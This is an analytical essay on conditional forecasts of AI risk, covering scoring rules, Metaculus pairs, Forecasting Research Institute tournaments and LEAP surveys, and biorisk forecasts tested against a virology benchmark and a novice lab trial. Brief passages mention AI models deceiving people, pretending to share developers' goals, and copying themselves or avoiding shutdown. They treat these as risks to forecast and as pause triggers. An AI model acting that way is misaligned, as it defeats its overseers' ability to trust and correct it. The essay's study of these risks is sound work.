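Dated promises have a different weakness, which is that they can take effect too late or too early. OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, used capability levels, so the company didn't have to predict that its models would go from High to Critical in about seven months of 2026. If it had instead promised the strongest cyber safeguards by 2028, they would have come more than a year too late. With a 2024 deadline, it would have paid for them long before it had a model that needed them.

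So far, companies have kept these commitments when doing so required fairly little sacrifice. Anthropic says it added the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and OpenAI's pauses in August lasted weeks and followed an actual break-in. Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading company would pause alone for a significant time because of such a policy. Nothing in 2026 clearly contradicts him, since the known reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour in tests.

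People also disagree about whether conditional promises were the right thing to ask for. One critic in the LessWrong thread argued that they took effort away from the more direct request that governments slow AI down by limiting the computing power used in training. Karnofsky answered that governments had shown even less interest in such limits. Both could be right. Agreeing on a condition may be easier than agreeing on an immediate limit, but the agreement achieves little if people abandon it when a model meets the condition.

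### Retroactive commitments and regulation by forecast

Supporters of retroactive commitments respond to shifting thresholds by asking what people would have promised before they had anything to lose. They imagine an agreement written in 2020 under which developers would pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. They argue that models have now done this, or come close enough, so companies should pause until, at a minimum, safety researchers agree on what safeguards to use and the companies have put them in place. On this view, a model that looks potentially dangerous is enough to justify a pause, even if it is unclear whether the model has fully met the condition.

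This is a useful check on how far standards have slipped. But someone writing the 2020 agreement today knows what AI went on to do and can choose conditions that have since been met. People in 2020 might also have feared deception because they expected it only in systems far more powerful than those that first showed it. In that case, their reason for pausing might not apply to the weaker systems. The policies companies actually published in 2023 are a fairer standard, because anyone can compare them with what the companies did later.

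Abaluck (2026), in the draft *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes taking the judgement away from the companies and basing it on risk instead of capability. He argues that a capability may be a poor guide to danger, or that tests may reveal it only after the dangerous change has happened. A government agency or an outside body would run several AI forecasting models with access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. The models would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the developer continued. If the estimate rose above a limit, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing further development. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a set period and people had checked the system.

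This is a risk threshold, so it needs the probability estimates that Koessler and colleagues considered too unreliable to be the sole basis for such decisions. Abaluck finds that the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the median member of the public but still worse than superforecasters. He would test them first on more frequent events, such as security incidents and benchmark results, and use human superforecasters alongside them. Good results on those events would be some reassurance, but they couldn't show that forecasts of an unprecedented disaster were accurate. Developers would also have a new reason to hide information, and he would punish them for hiding it with fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal penalties.

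He hasn't settled on a risk limit. He says a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly call for immediate action, but he accepts that a much smaller risk could justify a shutdown. If companies or legislators chose the limit, they would face the same commercial pressure that Anthropic described, though they would at least have to defend it openly.

Abaluck gives an example of a forecast precise enough for regulators to use. The condition is that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, to general users before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The outcome is an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with the model as a substantial cause. This mixed claim could mislead a regulator, because OpenAI might skip the safeguards only if tests had shown the model to be harmless. The forecast risk would then be low even if removing safeguards from a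 dangerous model would be disastrous. Abaluck recognizes that regulators need to know how much a given action would change the risk. They could learn from his forecasts that they need to act, but not which action to take.

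## How surveys and tournaments separate the two questions

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, but they can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If it doesn't, they usually cancel the question. This rewards honest answers but gives forecasters little reason to work hard on questions whose conditions they think are unlikely. Many forecasters think AGI within a few years is unlikely.

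### Called-off bets and annulled questions

An unconditional forecast is easy to score. The Brier score, a common rule, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the distance from the forecast. A forecaster who says 30% gets a penalty of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports r should expect a penalty of:

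p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if r equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is called proper. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends the idea to a forecaster who gives a separate forecast for each possible condition. Once people know which condition occurred and what followed, they can score the matching forecast with an ordinary rule such as the Brier score and ignore the others.

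A called-off bet works the same way. In the standard form of a bet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* takes from Bruno de Finetti, the bettor pays a share of the stake and receives the whole stake if a proposition is true. A called-off bet also refunds the bettor's payment if a stated condition fails. For example, a ticket might cost $15 and pay $100 if AGI arrives by 2070 and a specified harm follows. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2070, the buyer gets the $15 back.

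With L for the arrival of AGI and C for the harm, the buyer gains 1 − q of the stake if both happen, loses q if only L happens, and otherwise breaks even. The bet is fair when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

P(L and C) × (1 − q) = P(L and not C) × q

Solving for q gives P(L and C) / P(L), which is the conditional risk P(C | L). A buyer who thinks AGI is nearly certain and a seller who thinks it is very unlikely can therefore agree that $15 is a fair price.

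Metaculus added "conditional pairs" in February 2023. Each pair links two yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child, and forecasters estimate the chance that the child resolves Yes both if the parent resolves Yes and if it resolves No. In the example in Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it didn't.

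Only one of the two forecasts gets a score. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives a weather example. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls (cancels without scoring) the question "If it does not rain today, will it rain tomorrow?" and scores the other forecast normally the next day.

A pair of conditional forecasts can reveal a disagreement that separate forecasts of timing and risk don't show. Suppose two people both put AGI by 2050 at 50% and an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. One thinks the risk is 9% with AGI by 2050 and 1% without it, while the other thinks it is 5% either way. If AGI arrived by 2050, only the first would raise their estimate of the risk.

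Metaculus requires every yes-or-no question to have a clear way to resolve as No. In practice, a pair about AGI therefore needs one date by which AGI must arrive and another by which the harm must happen, which makes it a mixed claim. The parent question also has to be well defined. Metaculus could not resolve a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" because the term's meaning varied between researchers and fusion methods, and nobody received a score. A parent question about "AGI" could also prove impossible to resolve.

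### Why forecasters neglect unlikely conditions

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance of AGI by 2030 and quickly guesses that, if it arrives by then, the risk of a stated harm is 20%. An afternoon of reading would bring her to the correct figure, 5%. If the question is scored, that correction would lower her expected penalty by (0.20 − 0.05)², or 0.0225. If the tournament pays $100 for each 0.01 reduction in the penalty, the afternoon would be worth $225 on a question certain to be scored, but only $4.50 on this one, which has a 2% chance of being scored.

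A forecaster still does best by answering honestly, but carelessness costs her almost nothing. Even if she knew the right answer was 5% and reported 50% to alarm people, she would expect to lose only about $40. Forecasters who expect AGI by 2030 have the strongest reason to work on the question, but they may also be unusually worried about it, so the most careful answers won't necessarily come from a balanced group.

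Forecasters can also choose which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows how this can go wrong on a platform that ranks people by their average Brier score. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the probability exactly. If she thinks a conditional risk is 40% and says so, her best possible score is 0.16, which would make her average worse. Someone with the same average who thinks the risk is 2% can expect answering to improve it, so if both act in their own interest, only the 2% estimate is published.

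Organizers can reduce these problems by choosing conditions that will be settled soon. The pairs in Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), for example, were part of a tournament that ran for about 14 months. This doesn't help with forecasts of extinction by 2100, because no one can score them in time to pay a prize, and no forecaster would be alive to receive one if extinction happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, has tried a different method, called reciprocal scoring. Forecasters give their own estimates and also predict what other forecasters will say, and those who predict the group most accurately score best. The institute hopes that the best way to predict a careful group is to work out what the evidence supports. An organizer can score forecasts this way without waiting for the outcome, and could do so even if the forecasts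 depend on a condition that never comes true. But the method can't detect an error that the whole group shares.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Its AI extinction questions were all tied to dates. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%.

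People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though that expert group had only five people. Hadshar says these lower estimates may deserve more weight if people who predict the group well are also more accurate about the distant future. That link is unproven, and there is another explanation for the superforecasters' high scores. They outdid the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

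The dated questions combined arrival and danger. The main disputes in the teams' written arguments were whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist by the given date and whether it would have a plausible way of causing the disaster in question. A forecaster who doubted either one could give a very low probability.

After the tournament, the institute ran a survey that asked conditional questions. The table gives the median answers. Its top row gives the respondents' median forecasts from the tournament. "AGI" means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that brings a comparably profound change. "Transformative AI" means that world output in some year is more than 15% above the highest previous year.

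| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, tournament forecast | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

When both groups assumed that AGI would come by 2070, the experts' estimate of extinction risk this century went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. If they had disagreed only about when AGI would arrive, their answers should have roughly matched under that assumption, so most of the disagreement about this century seems to be about how dangerous AGI is. Moving the deadline for extinction to 2200 narrowed the gap more, to a little over two times. Superforecasters seem to have thought that if AGI did lead to extinction, it might take a long time.

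Differences in wording weaken both comparisons. The tournament question was whether AI would cause extinction, but the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, was "What is the probability of human extinction", with no mention of the cause. The superforecasters' tournament median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1%, the same as their answer given AGI. Some of the apparent rise from 0.225% may therefore come from people including nuclear war or pandemics, and the figures for 2200 allow another century for those.

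Taken at face value, the superforecasters' numbers are consistent. In the same survey, their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. Multiplying that by the 1% risk if AGI arrives by then gives 0.13%. The total would reach 0.225% if the risk were about 0.11% in the other 87% of cases, which include those where AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100.

The same check works less well for transformative AI. Superforecasters gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, so the risk from scenarios where it arrives by then is about 0.04%, or a sixth of their total. Most of the risk they saw must come from scenarios where the economy doesn't grow that fast by 2070. This supports the earlier objection that a condition based on economic growth can miss much of the danger.

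For the AI experts, 6% given AGI and 2% overall are compatible only if the chance of AGI by 2070 is no more than one in three. At 50%, the AGI path alone would give 3%. But even if their median for AGI was 50%, that wouldn't show that any expert had contradicted themselves, because group medians don't have to multiply. Consider three invented forecasters who think only AGI could cause extinction:

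| Forecaster | Chance of AGI | Risk given AGI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| C | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **1%** | **0.3%** |

All three are consistent, yet the first two medians multiply to 0.1%, a third of the median total. This can happen because the median in each column can come from a different person. In the real survey, the number of experts behind each figure also varied, from 21 to 23. To check properly for contradictions, one would have to compare each person's own answers.

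### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

The institute now asks about AI regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations, along with superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute asked them about arrival and danger in successive surveys in 2026.

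Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth survey, or "wave", held in April and May. AGI meant an AI system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050. Together, these medians imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (50% of 80%), not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

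Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June, covered the danger. The outcome was a catastrophe, related to AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
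| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks by then. Because both cases include a date, these are mixed claims, and the forecast for rapid progress doesn't apply if AI first reaches that level in 2034.

The institute's headline was that rapid progress makes a catastrophe "roughly 5x" more likely. That fits the later dates, but for 2030 the ratio is about 12. One likely reason the later ratios are lower is that progress could be slow until 2030 and then speed up. A world with only a capable assistant in 2030 may have superhuman AI by 2045, and the 1% and 2% figures include that danger. The fivefold ratio therefore probably understates how much more dangerous experts think the world would be with superhuman AI than if it never arrived. It also compares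 two group medians, so the typical expert's own ratio could be different.

In the rapid column, the experts also put half of this century's risk after 2050, at least 20 years after AI reaches the level, which suggests that they expected the danger to last. If they are right about the timing, two decades without a disaster after 2030 would be only moderate evidence that they had overestimated the risk.

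Some of the other conditional forecasts in Wave 9 can be checked much sooner. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025. The median expert expected losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress by 2030 was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. The forecasts for 2026 also differed, at $25 billion in the slow case and $31 billion in the rapid case. AI progress in 2030 can't cause losses in 2026, so that gap must reflect what rapid progress by 2030 would imply about AI now. A similar inference may explain part of the gap in catastrophe risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Series* also warns that it is difficult to infer causes from conditional comparisons. After 2031, researchers could compare actual losses with the forecast for whichever case occurred, though accuracy about cybercrime would be limited evidence of accuracy about mass death.

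### Disputes over LEAP's scenarios

A reader needs a probability for each scenario to turn the Wave 9 figures into one overall risk. LEAP's first wave, in 2025, seemed to provide these. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of a slow one, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the catastrophe risk under moderate progress lies between the slow and rapid figures, the overall risk by 2100 is between 4% and 8%.

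However, the 23% came from asking panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why the difference matters. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. On average, she expects a share of 23% of 90% plus 77% of 20%, or 36%. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is 36%, even though her probability of rapid progress is only 23%.

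Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. Nobody knows how many panelists reasoned this way. The instructions and scenario descriptions took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster who took part said he had misunderstood the question. Many others may simply have given their probability of each scenario, in which case the original report was roughly right by accident.

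The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a forecast of the panel's votes can be scored by counting them. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that he would trust the panel as a whole more than any single expert, and that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. Titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question that can be scored. That would take panelists some time, but it would separate their beliefs about AI from their predictions of how other panelists would vote. Wave 8's AGI question was clearer because it asked for a probability, though panelists still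 had to predict how the others would vote.

Another objection was that the slowest scenario was too fast. In that scenario, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) called this close to AGI and argued that making it the lowest option would push people towards expecting fast progress. Bouchard thought the lowest option should have been a world where AI barely improves.

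Connacher Murphy, who led the report, replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so a world with less progress would count as slow. He said some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. A supporter of the survey added that respondents had not given the slow scenario much weight, so they evidently didn't think it would be hard to reach. Bouchard answered that if 95% had chosen it, people could have cited that as proof that the wording did no harm. Only a second version of the question, given to other people, could show how much the wording mattered.

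Bouchard is right on that last point, and the effect can be enormous. In an earlier study by the institute, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When people had to answer as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. Murphy replied that this was a problem specific to measuring very low probabilities. That may mean the scenario question is unaffected, but the Wave 9 risk figures include some very low probabilities, such as the 0.08% by 2030.

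The complaint about a missing lowest scenario matters less when panelists use the scenarios as conditions. They can estimate the risk if AI progress is slow without judging how likely slow progress is. The scenarios' ambiguity is harder to avoid, because someone still has to decide in 2030 which condition has been met, and METR's and OpenAI's figures already differ on how long a task AI can handle.

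### A question without a date

In its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the research group AI Impacts asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences a conditional question that gave no date for the condition or the outcome. Respondents assumed that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

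The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both surveys, although the median date for such machines moved 13 years earlier over the same year. We would expect this if most respondents treated arrival and danger as separate matters. Individual researchers may still have changed their views, because a median can stay the same when individual answers change, especially if people favor round numbers such as 5%.

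The question has no deadline, so it includes harm that comes long after 2100. But that also means there is no set date for scoring the answers against what happened, and the respondents are experts in building AI rather than forecasting its effects. "Extremely bad" is broader than extinction, so the 5% isn't directly comparable with the 6% that AI experts gave after the 2022 tournament.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

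Even if no one can score a forecast of extinction for decades, forecasters can look for earlier events that ought to change it. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find such events. Interviewers asked experts to build "conditional trees", in which each branch is a possible answer to a forecasting question. An invented tree might begin with whether testers find by 2028 that a model can copy itself to other computers without help. Each answer would lead to a question about regulation by 2030, and each branch would end with the risk of extinction given those answers. Unlike Carlsmith's chain of premises, which follows a single path to disaster, a tree also includes the paths that follow a "no".

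In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute drew 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then gave the conditional forecasts needed to calculate each question's "value of information", which is how much they would expect to learn from its answer about whether AI will cause extinction by 2100.

As an example of such a measure, suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a test will reveal a dangerous ability, which would raise her estimate to 8%. If the test finds nothing, her estimate drops to 1.33%, which keeps the weighted average at 2%. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.0196 before the test and averages 0.0192 after it. An oracle who revealed whether extinction would happen would reduce the penalty to zero, so the test achieves about 2% of the oracle's reduction. The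 test improves her forecast only slightly on average because she probably won't get the result that would quadruple her estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for such questions in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a 2023 study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

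The best of these near-term questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. Part of the reason is that a question can narrow the expected gap only if the two sides disagree about its answer. Each side's possible revisions have to average out to its present view, or it should already have changed its mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sides start at 20% and 1%:

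| | Concerned side | Sceptical side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find the ability | 60% | 10% | |
| Risk now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Risk if they find it | 25% | 8.2% | 16.8 points |
| Risk if they don't | 12.5% | 0.2% | 12.3 points |

Either result brings the sides closer because it surprises one side more than the other. If both had given the same chance of finding the ability, the expected gap would have stayed at 19 points. So a capability that everyone expects by 2030 can't be expected to settle the argument, even if it sounds alarming.

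The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This question covered more harms as well as a longer period, so the longer period can't account for all of the agreement. But the result is consistent with the survey after the 2022 tournament, where moving the deadline for extinction to 2200 narrowed the disagreement more than assuming AGI by 2070 did.

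## Biological risk: a forecast whose condition was met

AI has not yet reached the capability levels named in most of the forecasts described so far. But within months of one survey on biological risk, AI reached a level that most of the forecasters had expected it to reach after 2030.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked how each of 13 possible AI abilities would change that estimate. One was matching the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. If AI had that ability, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5%. Some of the other abilities raised it by a similar amount,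 and the superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 1.5% forecast was for 2028 if AI got the test result in the first quarter of 2026. The forecast therefore states risk by both capability level and date.

In July 2025 TIME reported the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% as a fivefold increase in the risk of a pandemic. But the 0.3% was an overall forecast, which already allowed for some chance that AI would gain the ability in time. If the experts had put that chance at, for example, 10%, the risk without the ability would be about 0.17%, and the ability would raise it ninefold.

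Forecasters differ far more than that about the size of the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 people a similar question about 2028. The median answer was also 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

### The effect of safeguards

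The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median risk estimate was 1.25%, slightly below their estimate for a high score on the virology test. Group medians are too rough for the small gap to mean much, but it is odd that the estimates are so close, because helping half of all non-experts make a virus sounds much more dangerous than answering questions about one. Experts who saw the test as only a test should have given the score a much smaller effect, so many of them seem to have taken it as a sign that AI could help someone make a pathogen.

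The experts' median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies had effective protection against jailbreaks and the law required firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The institute's summary also includes a requirement that companies keep the weights of the leading models private. Together, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The experts judged the measures as a package, so the figure doesn't show how much any one of them would help. The package was incomplete when AI reached the level because, according to TIME, the law did not yet require firms to screen orders.

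### A test score that came early

The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, with 322 multiple-choice questions developed with the help of 57 virologists. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), many questions came from problems the virologists had run into in their own experiments, and the answers were meant to be hard to find with a search engine. For comparison, experts answered questions from their own subfields that they had not helped write or review. OpenAI's GPT-4o outscored 53% of these experts, and its newer model o3 outscored about 95%.

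The forecast's condition compared AI with the best of five teams, not with individual virologists. Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio to make that comparison and found that o3 already matched the top team. The survey had run from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME, and the respondents hadn't known that SecureBio was testing models for this ability.

Most experts had expected AI to acquire the abilities on the list between 2030 and 2040. If the researchers had asked only for the risk in 2028, most respondents would have answered on the assumption that AI would still be well short of that level. Because the researchers also asked what the risk would be if AI reached that level, they had an estimate for the situation that actually arose, which is the main advantage of the conditional form.

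But the early result also showed that the experts had misjudged AI, which could affect the 1.5% forecast as well as the date. Someone who expects a top score in 2035 may imagine the AI of 2035, which can do many other things, such as guiding a beginner through months of work. Respondents had to suppose that the score came in early 2026, but they may still have pictured a more capable system than o3. If so, o3 met the condition as worded but lacked abilities they had assumed when making their forecasts.

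### Why years without an epidemic settle so little

One way to check the 1.5% figure is to see whether an epidemic happens. If the yearly risk p stays the same, the chance of n years in a row without an epidemic is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares the experts' two figures.

| Years without an epidemic | Chance if the yearly risk is 0.3% | Chance if it is 1.5% | Odds in favour of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
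| 1 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 1.13 to 1 |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 190 | 57% | 5.7% | 10 to 1 |

The odds in the last column assume that an observer starts out thinking the two figures equally likely. Each quiet year multiplies the odds by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. To find when they reach ten to one, solve:

(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ = 10

n = ln 10 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 190

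It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by ten to one. The forecast covers only 2028, and if no epidemic occurs that year, the observer's confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to 50.3%.

An epidemic would be much stronger evidence. It is five times as likely in any year at a risk of 1.5% as at 0.3%, so a single one would raise the same observer's confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 83%. But people would first have to agree that humans had caused it, and they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. AI might also have had nothing to do with it, since Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as human-caused in their survey.

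The yearly risk also won't stay the same for 190 years, because AI and the safeguards will both change. If governments and companies adopted the whole package of safeguards, the experts' forecast would be about 0.4%, and a quiet decade would be even weaker evidence about whether 1.5% had been right for a world without the package. Nobody could confirm the 0.4% by waiting either, since distinguishing it from 0.3% at the same odds would take about 2,300 years.

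Small yearly risks matter when the harm is large. An extra 1.2 percentage points of yearly risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

### A trial with 153 beginners

AI can add to the risk in the way the experts feared only if its advice helps people do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise have done. This can be tested in weeks, and Active Site, a nonprofit, tested it in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

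Participants spent eight weeks on tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus. They got safety training and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who judged their results didn't know who had used AI. The developers' safety classifiers were off. One of the available models was o3, which had matched the top team on the virology test.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results don't show the large benefit that the test scores might suggest, though a difference of one person is too small to show that AI hindered people.

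So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Taken together, these results most likely mean that AI helped a little.

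Hong and colleagues suggest why a model that does so well on the test might help so little. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, and beginners, unlike experts, may be unable to judge whether an answer makes sense or what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

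### What forecasters had expected

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the trial's results.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The trial's limited power doesn't explain why the forecast of 27% was so far off. If that had been the true success rate, about 21 of the 77 people with AI should have finished the core tasks, but only four did. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, though the groups were small. Virologists mainly overestimated how well beginners would do in general. Their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, which is close to the pooled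 estimate of 1.4 times.

The median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 then fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Estimates also moved closer together, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group.

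The forecast was for 2028, when people would be using much better models, and an attacker faces other obstacles besides laboratory skill. Both facts may help explain why the drop was only a third after such a large surprise.

Respondents also said what they would conclude if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models:

| Result of the repeat | Median risk of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% succeed with AI | 0.3% |
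| 25% succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% succeed with AI | 1.3% |

By these answers, each extra ten percentage points of success adds a little over 0.2 points to the yearly risk. Nobody can observe a change that small in the number of epidemics, but a laboratory can measure success rates in eight weeks, and the forecasters have already said what risk they would assign to a given rate. Their answers are rough. The same forecasters had put the risk at 0.3% when they expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, which doesn't fit well with 0.7% for a repeat in which 25% succeed. They may have been reacting to the gap between the groups, since they had expected AI to roughly double the success rate in the first trial, and in the imagined repeat it multiplies the rate by five.

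*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also bases its condition on what people can do. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that a separate study of attack planning finds a significant effect. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The trial doesn't show a rise in ability that large, but its results don't quite rule one out, because the 95% interval for the core tasks extends to 2.62 times the internet-only rate, which would be about 17%. The tasks were also simpler than the whole job of making a virus, so success in the trial would not by itself meet this condition.

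### Which forecast applies now

AI has reached the capability level as the 2025 survey worded it, so the median expert's forecast for 2028 is 1.5%, unless safeguards bring it down. Few forecasters seem to have raised their estimates that far. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after Active Site contacted the institute in August 2025, at least four months after SecureBio had published o3's score. The median forecast was still 0.3% before the trial's results came out, when it should have been near 1.5% if people had reacted to the score as the earlier experts said they would.

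These respondents were a different group. Some may not have known about the score, and others may have expected safeguards to cancel its effect. But some may have known about o3, seen no sign of a new danger and decided that the test meant less than it had seemed to. That would count against the original 1.5%. The institute told TIME that it planned to question the first group again, which would better test whether people change their minds as they predicted.

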